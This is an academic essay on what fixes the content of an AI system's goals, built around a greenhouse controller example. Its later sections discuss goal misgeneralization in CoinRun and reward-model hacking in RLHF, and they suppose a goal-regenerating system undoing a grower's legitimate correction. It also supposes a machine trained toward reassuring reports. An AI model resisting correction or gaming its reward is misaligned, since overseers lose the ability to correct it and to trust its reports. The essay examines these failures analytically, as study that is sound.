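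Martínez identifies the content with the whole cluster of properties instead of choosing among them. The cluster is held together by whatever mechanism makes its members occur together. For his peach detector, that mechanism is probably the reproduction of peaches. He has to specify the most specialised mechanism. Otherwise, if the whole Earth regulated itself, the content might include the planet's iron core. In the greenhouse, the mechanism is the flow of heat from the air to the leaves, which the lamp bypasses. Once the cluster has broken up, the theory doesn't determine which part the machine should keep.

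The same difficulty arises when translating between models. As long as air and leaves have the same temperature, that temperature meets both of Wentworth and Lorell's conditions, just as the temperature of a gas does. Their theorem shows that if two models make the same predictions and each has a variable that meets both conditions, the two variables are renamed versions of each other. With the lamp on, the models make different predictions, so the theorem doesn't apply, and we can no longer work out a shared temperature from the air or the leaves alone.

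Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, argues that some simple states have indeterminate content, much as a vague word has no exact boundary, so there may be no fact about exactly what they represent. His evidence is that philosophers disagree about what a correct theory should say the frog's state represents, even before they apply one. He expects states that take part in reasoning, such as human beliefs, to have more definite contents.

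This is quite plausible for frogs, and it may well be true of the greenhouse machine. But the machine must still either heat the air or not. The grower could run it for a few more winters with the lamp and keep only the control states that protected the leaves. That would settle the machine's goal from then on by giving it a more specific one, but it wouldn't show what the old goal had been.

### Two contents for one state

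Even without a new heater, a state can have more than one content, as with Kolchinsky and Wolpert's agent that knows about two equally good sources of food. In a version small enough to check by hand, a forager knows of one meal to the north and another to the south. Each meal is equally likely to be in either of two places, so the forager's memory holds two bits. The forager needs only one meal to survive. It goes north first, and if it finds nothing in the place it remembers, it still has time to go south.

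The agent still finds the southern meal if we scramble its memory of the north, and it finds the northern meal as usual if we scramble its memory of the south. If we scramble both, it starves a quarter of the time. It needs only one of the two bits, and it can use either. The same inner state therefore means "food at this northern place" under one optimal intervention and "food at this southern place" under the other.

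If an upgrade erases the southern memory, the state keeps its whole meaning under the first interpretation and loses it under the second.

A small penalty for the second trip would break the tie, because losing the northern memory would do slight harm. But the content would then depend on a penalty that hardly matters to the forager. The simulations by Sowinski and colleagues also gave a sensible amount of meaningful information only when very small losses were ignored, and ignoring them here would bring back the tie.

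### Where the machine ends

Kolchinsky and Wolpert assume that the division between a system and its environment stays the same, and leave growing systems for later work. A bacterium's membrane makes it fairly easy to say where the system ends, but a computer program has no similar boundary. If the grower overwrites the greenhouse program with a better one, the system survives if we define it as the box, but not if we define it as the old program.

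The problem gets worse when a program has copies. Suppose a machine has a 90% chance of staying in service for a year if it can tell how warm the air is, and a 50% chance if we scramble that information, so the information adds 40 percentage points. Now suppose ten greenhouses run copies of the same program, the copies survive or fail independently, and we count the program as surviving if at least one copy does. Its chance of survival is almost 100% with the information and about 99.9% without it, so the information adds only about 0.1 percentage points, even though nothing inside any greenhouse has changed. With the 10% tolerance that Brand and colleagues used for their bacteria, the temperature register would now mean nothing.

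Bartlett and colleagues hold that viability emerges from the dynamics of an agent and its environment. Even if this is right, we need to know which part of the world is the agent before we can ask whether it has died.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the division that gives the most semantic information, or the most valuable information, and using the same method to detect agents automatically. The researcher would then no longer have to make the choice. But if we measure viability by negative entropy, both the amount of meaningful information and its value add up across unrelated systems. Two machines in unrelated greenhouses, with one meaningful bit each, have two meaningful bits when counted as a single system, so the rule would select the pair over either machine. Someone also has to list the possible divisions, and any such list depends on a model of what parts the world has.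 The boundary is therefore part of an ontology and may move when the ontology changes.

Selection-based theories can avoid this boundary, but they require knowing which earlier items a state descends from. Neander and Alexander Rosenberg propose tracing a trait's line of descent and dividing it wherever selection for a particular effect starts or stops. This works well for hearts and ordinary copies of a program. But suppose an engineer averages the settings of two machines, one that keeps a tomato greenhouse at 18 °C and one that keeps a mushroom cellar at 12 °C. The resulting machine has a target of 15 °C, but nobody ever kept a machine because it had that target.

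### Comparison with direct translation

A functional account handles stability better than de Blanc's matching procedure. De Blanc assumes that the agent's possible sensor readings and actions never change, and leaves the problem of replacing sensors and motors to others. His method therefore doesn't cover a greenhouse that gets a new kind of thermometer. A functional account covers this case, provided that whatever reads the thermometer changes with it.

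Translation is more determinate, at least in principle, because it gives every state in the new model a utility. But it may assign that utility for a bad reason. Suppose the lamp had been among the machine's possible actions from the start, and the thermometer hangs in the air. De Blanc's formula rewards maps that preserve sensor readings, so it would tend to match "warm air, cold leaves" with the old state "warm". The machine would then give the new state the full utility of "warm" even though the plants were freezing. A functional account would more often give no answer, which is less convenient, but the grower would at least learn that there is a choice to make.

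How faithful a translated goal is depends on what the grower wrote, while the fidelity of a functional goal depends on what the grower selected. For the original puzzle about caloric, selection is the better guide. With open vents, the air has the same thermal energy on warm and cold nights, so thermal energy can't explain why some plants lived. The air's entropy is higher on the cold nights, when plants died. If the grower chose the control state by its results over several winters, that history rules out thermal energy and entropy and leaves temperature.

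The machine would still have to work this out before it could act on it. De Blanc's procedure needs only the two models, which the agent already has. A functional account also needs a record of past winters and a correct explanation of them, which the machine has to produce with its new concepts. A mistake in that explanation could give it the wrong goal, even if its control state had a definite content. A designer could use both methods, using translation to find candidates and history to eliminate those that never helped the plants. That would rule out thermal energy and entropy, but the grower would still have to choose between the air and the leaves.

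## Experiments in which senses are inverted, labels swapped or goals deleted

Suppose somebody replaces the greenhouse thermometer with one wired backwards, so that its reading falls as the air warms. The machine then heats the greenhouse on warm nights and lets the plants freeze on cold ones. The proof about renamed states assumes that whatever reads the thermometer changes to match, but doesn't show how this could happen without an engineer. A few researchers have built or proposed systems that recover from such changes by themselves.

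### Robots that see left as right

Ezequiel Di Paolo, in *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (2000), gave simulated robots a similar problem. He used artificial evolution to breed robots that steered towards one light after another, also favouring those whose artificial neurons kept their activity within bounds. This is a simple form of homeostasis, the regulation of inner conditions to keep them in a suitable range. Di Paolo then swapped left and right in the robots' vision, and at first they could no longer steer towards the lights. In most cases this failure pushed neurons out of their range, which caused nearby connections to change. After a long period of failure, the robots steered towards the lights again. They also recovered from drastic changes to the strength of their sensors and motors.

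The design follows the theory of W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, which *A framework for adaptive behaviour* (Di Paolo, 2006) explains for students. An animal has "essential variables", such as body temperature and blood sugar, which have to stay within limits if it is to survive. One feedback loop runs through its senses and actions. When an essential variable leaves its limits, a second loop starts to change the parameters that control behaviour. The animal has adapted if it reaches a new equilibrium. Ashby called such a system ultrastable. It needs only a signal that its current behaviour isn't working, not a description of good behaviour. That makes the idea attractive for goals that have to survive a change of ontology, because the signal need not depend on any model of the world.

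In the robots, the essential variables are the activity levels of single neurons, and no robot dies when these levels go out of range. Di Paolo sees a general difficulty in explaining how a variable can be essential to an animal that survives when the variable goes out of bounds.

There is also no natural link between a neuron staying in range and a robot being near a light. Evolution had to create one by rewarding both at once, and this didn't always work. If a robot's neurons stay in range while it drives away from the light, its connections never start to change, so it never recovers.

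Hiroyuki Iizuka and Di Paolo tried to fix this in a follow-up in 2008. Their robot had a round body, two motors, four light sensors and eight neurons, each connected to all the others. The connections started at random in every trial, so the robot had to find a working set during its own lifetime. They changed by this rule:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta_{ij}\,(1 - z_i)\,p(z_j), \qquad p(z_j) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } z_j > \gamma \\ 1 - z_j/\gamma & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

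Here $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the firing rates of the two neurons, between 0 and 1, and $\eta_{ij}$ sets how fast the connection changes and in which direction. When neuron $j$ fires faster than the threshold $\gamma$, the connection stops changing. Evolution set the values of both $\eta_{ij}$ and $\gamma$.

Iizuka and Di Paolo biased the neurons to fall quiet when no light reached the sensors. They also ran half of the evolutionary trials in complete darkness, where they rewarded robots for having neurons *out* of range. A robot's score was

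$$F = \tfrac{1}{2}\, f_s\, f_h + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \bar f_s\, f_N$$

where $f_s$ is the share of time it spent near a light and $\bar f_s$ is the average of that share. In the light, $f_h$ is the average share of neurons within range, and in the dark, $f_N$ is the average share out of range. Restless neurons in the dark therefore earned nothing unless the robot was also good at finding lights.

They bred this design and two simpler ones for 4,000 generations, in ten separate runs each. Both simpler designs lacked the bias, and one also had no dark trials. Their scores levelled off at about 0.2 and 0.3, below the full design's. In the design with neither the bias nor dark trials, the neurons stayed in range almost all the time, whether or not the robot reached the lights.

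The researchers then took the best robot from each run, waited until it had found a working set of connections, and swapped its left and right sensors. They counted a robot as recovered if it approached at least ten lights in a row by the 300th light. All ten robots of the full design recovered in a high proportion of their 100 trials. The best robots could also recover when the sensors were returned to their original positions, which the robots of 2000 had not done. When a robot restarted from new random connections, it settled on very different connection values, so it regained the behaviour without regaining the same wiring.

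This is a good example of something that survives a change in the code because of what it does. But the aim came from selection, not from the neurons' stability. Evolution kept this rewiring rule because it had led earlier robots from random connections to the lights. By Papineau's standard, a robot that settles down far from any light has therefore malfunctioned. If we instead define viability as keeping the neurons in range, the same robot is viable, and information about where the light is has no value to it. The selection-based account describes this case better, although homeostasis produces the recovery.

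The choice of disruption also favored the robots. Swapping left and right doesn't change the total light falling on the four sensors, so a robot in the dark still had quiet neurons and kept rewiring. A fault that made darkness register as brightness might let the neurons settle in the dark. The lamp beside the greenhouse thermometer causes the same problem by removing the sign that anything is wrong.

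Living neurons can also become calm without doing anything useful. For *Neural Autopoiesis* (2020), Masumori, Sinapayen and colleagues grew cultures of 47 to 110 cells from the brains of rat embryos on a chip that could record and stimulate them. Shahaf and Marom had earlier stimulated much larger cultures once or twice a second, stopping whenever the cells gave a chosen response. With repetition, the cultures learned to give that response.

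Masumori and colleagues explain this by the timing of the cells' signals. The connection from neuron A to neuron B gets stronger when A fires just before B and weaker when B fires just before A. Suppose the experimenters stimulate A and stop when B fires. A has then fired before B but doesn't fire again straight afterwards, so the connection strengthens and the response that stopped the stimulation becomes more likely.

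When the small cultures couldn't learn a response that stopped the stimulation, they gradually reacted to it less. Simulated neurons did the same when the researchers made the weakening and strengthening parts of the timing rule unequal, for example by giving weakening a longer time window. The researchers interpret this as a network drawing a boundary between itself and what it can't control. That may be useful to a brain, but a greenhouse machine that reached a steady state by ignoring its thermometer would have lost its goal.

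### A network that feeds on digits

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, criticise earlier homeostatic machines because nothing was at stake in them. The designers chose an arbitrary quantity, called it homeostatic and told the system to keep it in range. In their view, sense data become meaningful when they matter to the upkeep of the system that senses them, which is close to Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition of semantic information. They compare their system to a drinker who must tell coffee from beer and also needs a drink now and then to stay at the right level of alertness.

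The system is a small neural network that classifies images of handwritten digits, and the digits affect its learning rate, which is how strongly it adjusts its connections after each example. The digits 5 to 9 raise the rate and 0 to 4 lower it. The rate starts at 0.005 and moves in steps of 0.0005. The network learns from every image in the ordinary way, but at regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the program also does the following:

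1. The network predicts a label for the current image.
2. If the predicted label is 5 or more, the program considers raising the learning rate by one step. Otherwise, it considers lowering it by one step.
3. It simulates training the network on the last 100 images at the new rate and at the current rate, and compares how accurately each version classifies those images.
4. If the new rate does better, the network "ingests" the digit and adopts that rate. Otherwise it rejects the digit and keeps the old rate.

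To change the rules, the researchers picked two of the ten classes at random and swapped their labels throughout the data. After a swap, every image of a zero might have the label "nine" and every image of a nine the label "zero". They varied the frequency from no swaps to 500 per epoch (one pass through the training data), which is one swap every 100 images. For comparison, they also trained networks with a constant learning rate and networks whose learning rate drifted at random. They ran each version 20 times, both on digits and on a similar set of clothing images.

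With no swaps, the network with a constant learning rate was the most accurate. The homeostatic network was slightly less accurate, and remained so up to about 10 swaps per epoch. At 500 swaps per epoch, the constant-rate network fell almost to chance (10% for ten equally common classes), while the homeostatic network kept improving. The networks with wandering rates gave very uneven results. In a further test, the frequency of swaps rose and fell over time. The homeostatic network quickly raised its learning rate when swaps became frequent but barely lowered it when they became rare, which may explain its relatively poor accuracy in later calm periods.

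The homeostatic network clearly handled frequent swaps better than the two alternatives, but it isn't clear that vulnerability contributed much. Man and colleagues write that a network that misidentifies a digit may also mispredict the digit's effect on it. In their published pseudocode, though, the effect depends on the network's predicted label, not the correct one. If the network mistakes a 9 for a 2, the 9 lowers the learning rate just as a real 2 would. So the digit only provides a possible direction for changing the learning rate, and the test on recent images determines whether the change is made.

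Choosing the direction by coin toss might work about as well. The network with a wandering rate doesn't rule this out, because it made no such test. An informative control would keep the test but replace the digits with coin tosses.

Man and colleagues also didn't compare their method with Adam, a widely used optimiser that adjusts its step size automatically. They argue that methods which build up momentum from past examples are unsuitable when the labels keep changing. That is a reason to expect Adam to do badly here, but only a comparison would show whether it does. They list other limits, such as using only two fairly simple image sets and repeating the same images in every epoch.

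Even if the homeostatic network beat every other method, the experiment wouldn't show that it can keep a goal. The programmers fixed its task, which was to give whatever labels were currently correct. The swaps changed the correct labels but not the task, so the experiment measured how quickly the network stopped giving the old answers.

Relearning labels quickly can be harmful when a goal depends on them. Suppose the greenhouse machine has to keep the air in whatever condition its training data label "warm", and somebody swaps the labels "warm" and "cold". A machine that relearns quickly will soon apply "warm" to cold air and let the plants freeze, while one that relearns slowly will protect them for longer. Fast relearning helps only if the goal is tied to the air's temperature rather than to the word "warm".

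The experiment would be more relevant if the researchers swapped the labels but let each image keep its old effect. At present, the effects move with the labels, so an image of a zero relabelled "nine" starts to raise the learning rate. If the network went on taking the same images under their new names when it needed a higher learning rate, that would be some evidence that its states track what the images do for it. Even then, the network would have no condition in which it dies. Man and colleagues worry about robots built for self-preservation and suggest empathy as a remedy, but this network has only a useful learning rate to preserve.

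Newer research has focused on how well such agents stay viable. *[Social] Allostasis* (2025) simulates a small society of artificial animals with signals modelled on hormones such as cortisol and oxytocin. The signals carry information about the surroundings and other agents, and they let an agent stay stable by reconfiguring its own regulation, which is called allostasis. In several changing environments, these agents remained more viable than agents that only reacted to disturbances. However, an agent can become better at staying viable without keeping any other goal. *When can activity dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit level dynamic properties* (2025) is closer to the question raised by the light-seeking robots. It examines when neurons that regulate themselves by local activity alone can preserve the behaviour of a whole circuit.

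### Deleting the goal

In July 2026, Ben Goertzel, who works on an AI system called Hyperon, proposed testing more directly whether a system has a goal by deleting the goal and seeing whether it comes back. His *Goals That Grow Back* distinguishes three ways of having a goal. A system *stores* a goal if it contains a sentence expressing it, such as a line in a prompt. The goal is *stable* if the system's deliberate changes to itself don't drift away from it. The system *possesses* the goal if, after someone deletes the sentence, its ordinary operation rebuilds a goal that works in roughly the same way and controls its behaviour again.

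His model is human honesty. Honest people notice deceptions, find evasion hard and remember how past lies hurt them, rather than keeping a sentence about honesty in the brain. If the commitment itself vanished, all this would probably bring it back. He thinks most present AI systems have nothing similar, because we can replace a language model's instructions with the opposite ones and it will follow those just as well.

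The proposal builds on his earlier work on goal stability. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, uses the mathematics of contractions. A contraction is a rule $F$ that always brings two points closer together:

$$d(F(x), F(y)) \le c\, d(x, y), \qquad c < 1$$

The function $F$ represents one round of self-modification, and each point it acts on is a possible state of the system's goals. Under suitable conditions, applying $F$ repeatedly leads from any starting point to the same fixed point, a state that $F$ leaves unchanged. If each round reduces the distance to the fixed point to at most $c = 0.9$ times its previous value, goals that start 10 units away are less than 1 unit away after 22 rounds. Goertzel calls this treatment semi-formal and only sketches the proofs.

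The theorem guarantees that the goals will settle, but not that they will settle on what the designers wanted. A system that started with exactly the right goal would move away from it if the fixed point lay elsewhere. Of the three tests for grounding a goal, a contraction helps with stability but not fidelity.

The 2026 proposal extends the idea beyond changes that a system chooses, to include damage, forgetting and tampering. Goertzel imagines a measure that is zero when the goal fully controls the system and rises as that control weakens. A system possesses a goal only if its ordinary operation brings the measure back down and damage raises it only in proportion to the size of the damage, so that a small injury never takes the system far from its goal.

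The standard choice for the dial is the expected time to recovery. If $T(s)$ is the average number of steps that the system needs to restore the goal from state $s$, and this number is finite, then until the goal is back,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[T(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t\right] = T(s_t) - 1$$

Each step uses up one step of the expected wait, so this dial falls on average by definition.

Goertzel uses "regenerative depth" to mean how much damage, and of what kinds, a goal can take and still return. To measure it, we would copy the system into a sandbox and damage the copy in controlled ways, such as deleting the statement of the goal, erasing some of the memories that support it, or cutting its links to action. We would then plot recovery time against the amount of damage. The measure should also predict recovery from kinds of damage left out of the original measurements, which would test the theory.

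His post gives no such measurements. He wrote that the mathematics was finished, that experiments would follow soon, and that the system's first measurement of regenerative depth would come from one agent with one monitored value. His claim that his OmegaClaw agents, a simplified version of Hyperon, can have goals is therefore based on their design.

Repair has to keep up with damage over many rounds. Suppose each round of self-modification and wear adds 3 points to the dial. If repair halves the reading before the next round, it never goes above 6. If repair removes only 2 points each time, the reading climbs by 1 point a round and reaches 100 after 100 rounds, though no single round does much harm. Goertzel wants a checkpoint, which he calls the gate, to compare damage with repair in this way before allowing each deliberate change. He also wants guaranteed resources for repair, because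 an attacker could otherwise destroy a goal indirectly by cutting off those resources.

In Hyperon, each important value would have its own region of the system's memory and a few explicit repair rules. One rule rebuilds a missing statement from the memories behind it, and another reconnects a statement that no longer influences decisions. The dial counts missing or disconnected statements. Every repair lowers the count, so the repairs must eventually finish.

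The rules that rebuild a value may run in different orders, depending on what survived the damage, and different orders might produce different values. Goertzel proposes to check every way the rules can overlap and confirm that the results behave identically. If they don't, he concludes that the system never held one definite value.

Suppose we delete the goal of the machine in the greenhouse. One rule rebuilds it from the temperature records as "keep the air warm", and another rebuilds it from the grower's reactions as "keep the plants alive". The two goals lead to the same behaviour until a blight arrives that spreads in warm air. Comparing them could reveal this conflict in advance, which would be very useful and which the record of past winters could not do alone. But the comparison can find only disagreements between the rules somebody wrote. If every rule relied on the temperature records,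 they would all produce "keep the air warm", whether or not the grower wanted that.

A goal's regrowth after deletion does not show what the goal is about. A machine could keep a thousand copies of its goal file and run a script that replaces any missing copy. It would recover from a great deal of damage, whatever goal the file contained. If the file contained "plenty of caloric", the script would restore those words after every deletion, even after the machine had switched to a model without caloric. Goertzel wants a goal to regrow from the system's thinking and memory and to regain control of behaviour, which is more demanding than restoring a file. But memories recorded in terms of caloric would still lead back to a goal about caloric.

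He does propose that any change to the system's structure that alters something a value depends on should come with a map from the old structure to the new one, like those programmers provide when they reorganise a database. The repair rules can then use the map to find where to reattach the value. But this is de Blanc's translation problem again, because somebody has to decide whether the map should send caloric to temperature, thermal energy or entropy.

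A reader of Goertzel's post raised what may be a bigger problem. The dial registers any movement away from the current goal, whether damage or a justified correction. Goertzel thinks that goals should change, but his gate compares the size of a change with the system's capacity for repair and doesn't test whether the change is good. Suppose the grower installs the infrared lamp, realises that the leaves matter more than the air, and edits the machine's goal to match. If the machine possesses its old goal deeply enough, it will treat the edit as damage and go back to warming the air.

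## What training makes the states of AI systems mean

The greenhouse machine got its control state from a grower who copied the machines that did well and wiped the others. Developers usually start with one neural network instead and adjust it repeatedly until it does what they want, so it isn't obvious that they have selected anything. If they haven't, then under a theory that derives meaning from selection, the network has no functions, so its goals have no content.

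### How training changes a network

Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine, in *Making AI Intelligible*, a woman called Lucie whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a program called SmartCredit gave her a credit score of 550. SmartCredit is a neural network with ten layers of 128 units. Each unit passes numbers to every unit in the next layer. The network has about 150,000 of these connections, each with a weight that sets how strongly one unit affects another.

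To train the network, the programmers fed in the details of a past customer and compared the output with the score that a human assessor had given. The program then made small changes to the network's weights that would have reduced the error, and repeated this for millions of old cases. With different data, the same program might have learned to predict people's political views or favourite films. So the training might explain why 550 is about credit, while the layers and units don't.

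The usual method is gradient descent. The error, or loss, $L$ depends on every weight $w$, and calculus shows which way to move each weight to reduce it. Each weight then moves a little in that direction:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Suppose the greenhouse machine has a single weight, its target temperature, and the loss is $(w - 18)^2$. If $w$ starts at 10 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the next three values are 11.6, 12.88 and 13.90. The target approaches 18, and nobody has to build a batch of machines with different targets and discard most of them.

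### Whether this is selection

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is a form of artificial selection. Weights that reduce the loss tend to persist, as traits that improve fitness do, and the function of a set of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss. They see a crucial difference from evolution in that mutations are random, while gradient descent changes weights to lower the loss. They don't think this matters, because both processes optimise for something and so let us distinguish normal from abnormal pursuit of a goal.

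Functions don't seem to require random variation. If mutations had tended to be helpful, hearts would still be here because earlier hearts pumped. A more awkward difference between gradient descent and natural selection is that gradient descent doesn't choose between rivals. The machine's target reached 13.90 because a calculation showed that a higher target would reduce the loss, not because anyone kept that machine in preference to one with a target of 12. Millikan's main condition for a function is that the item must be a copy of earlier items that did the job, and 13.90 isn't a copy of anything. Garson's requirement of a population is no easier to apply, because although the weights in a network affect one another's changes, gradient descent alters them all rather than keeping some and removing others.

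Millikan's other condition may help. It covers the products of a device whose function is to make such things, and developers design training algorithms to produce networks with a low loss. Shea's account fits more easily because it accepts learning from feedback. Once the target is near 18, it stays there because any move away would raise the loss. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) also appeal to learning in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They think it is less clear that AI models undergo the relevant kind of selection, but that learning alone may be enough. Gradient training therefore confers functions on Shea's theory, and probably on Millikan's too.

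"Lowering the loss" is too general to be the content of any state, though, because every weight in the network has that function. "Something that will promote fitness" is too general for the frog's state in the same way. We need to know how a particular state helps lower the loss.

Goldstein and Levinstein attribute content to activations rather than to the weights. Activations are the temporary patterns of activity that the weights produce in response to an input. A new prompt may produce a pattern that never occurred in training. Millikan can treat such a pattern like the chameleon's new shade of brown.

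### Words or the world

Developers first pre-train a language model, which means training it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast collection of text. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that current language models have trouble meeting the requirement of a suitable selection history. It concludes that the activations of a model with only pre-training represent which words tend to appear together (co-occurrence statistics) rather than the world.

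Pre-training rewards a model for predicting the likely next word, whether or not the resulting sentence is true. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of Poland moving its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, with few people hearing about it at first. A model that still completes "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" names the wrong city but makes the right prediction, because most people would still write "Warsaw".

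However, a model might represent the world as a means of predicting words. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that some understanding of physics would help a model predict the next word in a physics textbook. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the rules or the board. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate classifier that predicts from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares is black, white or empty. It was wrong only 1.7% of the time. When they edited the activations to change how the model represented a square, its predicted moves changed accordingly. The model seems to keep track of a board and use it, although its training rewarded only predicting the next move.

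Othello is a favourable case because its rules are a bit like a grammar that allows some moves and forbids others. Williams argues that showing a model represents facts about the real world requires further evidence. Many studies have found that relations between a model's activations mirror relations between things outside it. For example, the activations for colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours themselves. Such structural correspondences are easy to find, and Williams argues that they give a state content only if they help explain the system's success. A model's map of colours might instead be a map of how people use colour words, and that usage mirrors the colours because people use the words to describe them.

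To separate the two, Williams suggests using cases where they differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra". Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match either the real capitals or the common word pairs more closely, and see which adjustment improves its predictions more. In a similar 2023 experiment, Chen and colleagues moved the activations for a city away from those that matched its true latitude and longitude, and the models got worse at naming the city's country. But they tested only the real map, not one based on word use. They also counted true answers as successes, although a model with only pre-training succeeds by giving probable answers.

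The claim that pre-trained models represent only co-occurrence statistics therefore looks too sweeping, at least until somebody makes this comparison. The dispute matters less for goals. A state that tracks the location of Kraków in order to predict text would describe Poland without giving the model any goal concerning Poland. If a model with only pre-training has a goal, its training history supports no goal beyond predicting text.

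*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) extends this conclusion to fine-tuned models. It argues that developers train models to predict tokens throughout training, so if the models have implicit intentions, they intend to predict the missing token. But the most common kind of fine-tuning rewards something other than token prediction.

### Truth, approval and reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a language model's answers by standards such as honesty and helpfulness. A second network, called the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model.

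Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning on human ratings gives a model a function that involves the world. Raters reward true answers, so producing true answers becomes one of the model's functions, and a false answer is a failure even if it is the most likely text. Williams similarly holds that fine-tuning favours answers because of what they mean. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues instead that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards the beliefs that people express in text and ratings.

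We can compare these views by looking at cases in which truth, approval and reward come apart.

| Answer | True | Raters approve | High score from the reward model | Training reinforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary correct answer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistake that the raters share | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Truth that the raters reject | Yes | No | No | No |
| Long, confident nonsense that fools the reward model | No | No | Yes | Yes |

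When truth and approval differ, training follows approval. If the raters haven't heard about Kraków, they will mark "Kraków" wrong and "Warsaw" right. The frog's history was different, because a frog that snapped at dirt went hungry whatever anyone believed about the dirt. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) draws the same contrast and concludes that a language model has only a borrowed connection to the world, through its raters. Cojocariu also holds that only organisms can achieve a real connection, through experience that comes before language, and that no test conducted in words could detect it. The point about raters doesn't depend on these much stronger claims.

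Coelho Mollo and Millière have a good reply to the objection that AI systems merely borrow their meaning from people. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because they learned the word from others. This shows that a state can be about something through a chain of other people, but not that training favoured truth over approval when the two conflicted.

If we extend these views to goals, a fine-tuned model's goal might be to give true answers, to give answers its raters believe, or to get a high score. A high score is what makes training reinforce an answer, so saying that the model gives high-scoring answers because such answers scored highly in training explains very little, even though the score matches what training reinforces in every row of the table. Shea left "the machine stays in service" out of the greenhouse machine's goal for a similar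 reason. Answers scored highly mostly because raters approved of them, and partly because of any quirks in the reward model. On this history, "answers that raters would approve of" is the best single candidate, but somebody would still have to decide whether the quirks belong to the goal or count as mistakes.

These candidates are all about answers, not about changing anything outside the conversation, because the training never depended on such changes. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar point about SayCan, a robot whose language model splits a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps. Goals have a different direction of fit from factual statements, because a goal is met when the world changes to match it. Nobody trained SayCan's language model on whether the robot succeeded. They contrast SayCan with an agent in a virtual room that learns the name of an unfamiliar object, such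 as a "dax", and gets a reward for picking up the right one. That agent's training depends on what it does to the objects, so it could well have a goal about them.

The grower in the greenhouse faces the same choice. If the machine writes a report each morning and the grower rewards reports that sound reassuring, the machine's goal will be about reports. To give it a goal about plants, the grower has to base the reward on how the plants are doing.

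### Whether there is a goal to interpret

So far, we have assumed that a trained model has a state that works as a goal, and asked what that state is about. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, objects that teleosemantics always assumes something like this. It explains what a state is about once some mechanism uses that state as a guide, but not how a physical system first came to use any state in that way. We could reply that an earlier process of selection produced the mechanism, but Wu argues that we would still have to explain how the mechanism came to use content at all.

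Wu suggests that the difference may matter for language models. They clearly have "statistical encodings", which compress patterns in data, but they may not have states that they use according to what those states are about. Wu doesn't claim to prove this. The evidence is that models did worse when a problem's content no longer matched common associations. Most of it comes from studies published in 2023 and 2024, so it is weak evidence about current models.

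The objection isn't very convincing for a simple machine. The greenhouse heater comes on when a signal arrives, which we can describe in purely physical terms, and Papineau's consumers can be just as simple. A history of selection then gives the signal content without relying on any earlier content. Wu's definition also requires a mistake to count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just to an observer. A defender of teleosemantics can reasonably deny that simple content requires this.

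The objection is stronger for goals. Training can reward an outcome without producing any state inside the network that steers towards it. The network may instead have many habits, each of which scored well in its own circumstances. In that case there is no single goal whose content we could look up in the training history. Goldstein and Levinstein think language models clearly represent things, but in 2024 they found the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have stable dispositions to act, although the models' behaviour in games suggested that they might.

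### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. When researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

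This is called goal misgeneralization. The agent's skills carry over to the new situation, but it uses them to achieve the wrong outcome. If the agent dies or gets stuck, the researchers count that as a failure of capability instead.

The paper *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, always with the coin at the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, presumably because the coin is often on the way. The researchers think the difference of 3.63 percentage points may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The 2021 researchers made a similar comparison, using an invisible coin to work out how often an agent that ignored the coin would collect it by accident. Their agents missed the real coin less often than such an agent would, so they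 may not have been entirely indifferent to it.

A natural explanation is that the designers intended the agent's function to be getting the coin, but training selected for the function of reaching the end of the level. Neander's theory supports this, because it ties content to what a system responds to. If the agent responded to the end of the level rather than to the coin, its goal is to reach the end, and it achieves that goal even if it runs past the coin on the way.

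Yet the reward came from the coin. Reaching the end of a level with no coin there would have brought no reward. By Sober's test, training selected *for* getting the coin, just as the toy selected for small balls and not for red ones. Millikan's theory gives the same result, because the coin explains why the behaviour was rewarded. On her view, the selected function is the intended one, and an agent that runs past the coin has malfunctioned, like a frog that snaps at dirt.

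Neander's description is more useful for predicting the agent. The agent runs to the end of the level quite reliably, and calling this a failed attempt to get the coin wouldn't help us anticipate it. Millikan's description is more useful for finding out what went wrong in training, because it implies that the reward was fine and that the designers should change the levels.

That remedy works. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), another group repeated the experiment but placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of each training level. The reward still came from the coin, but an agent that just ran to the end would sometimes miss it. After this training, the agent went for coins anywhere in a level.

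A badly chosen reward, by contrast, selects a function that differs from the intended one on either theory. If the greenhouse machine's reward came from the thermometer reading, more varied winters wouldn't stop it from using the lamp beside the bulb, so the grower would have to change the reward.

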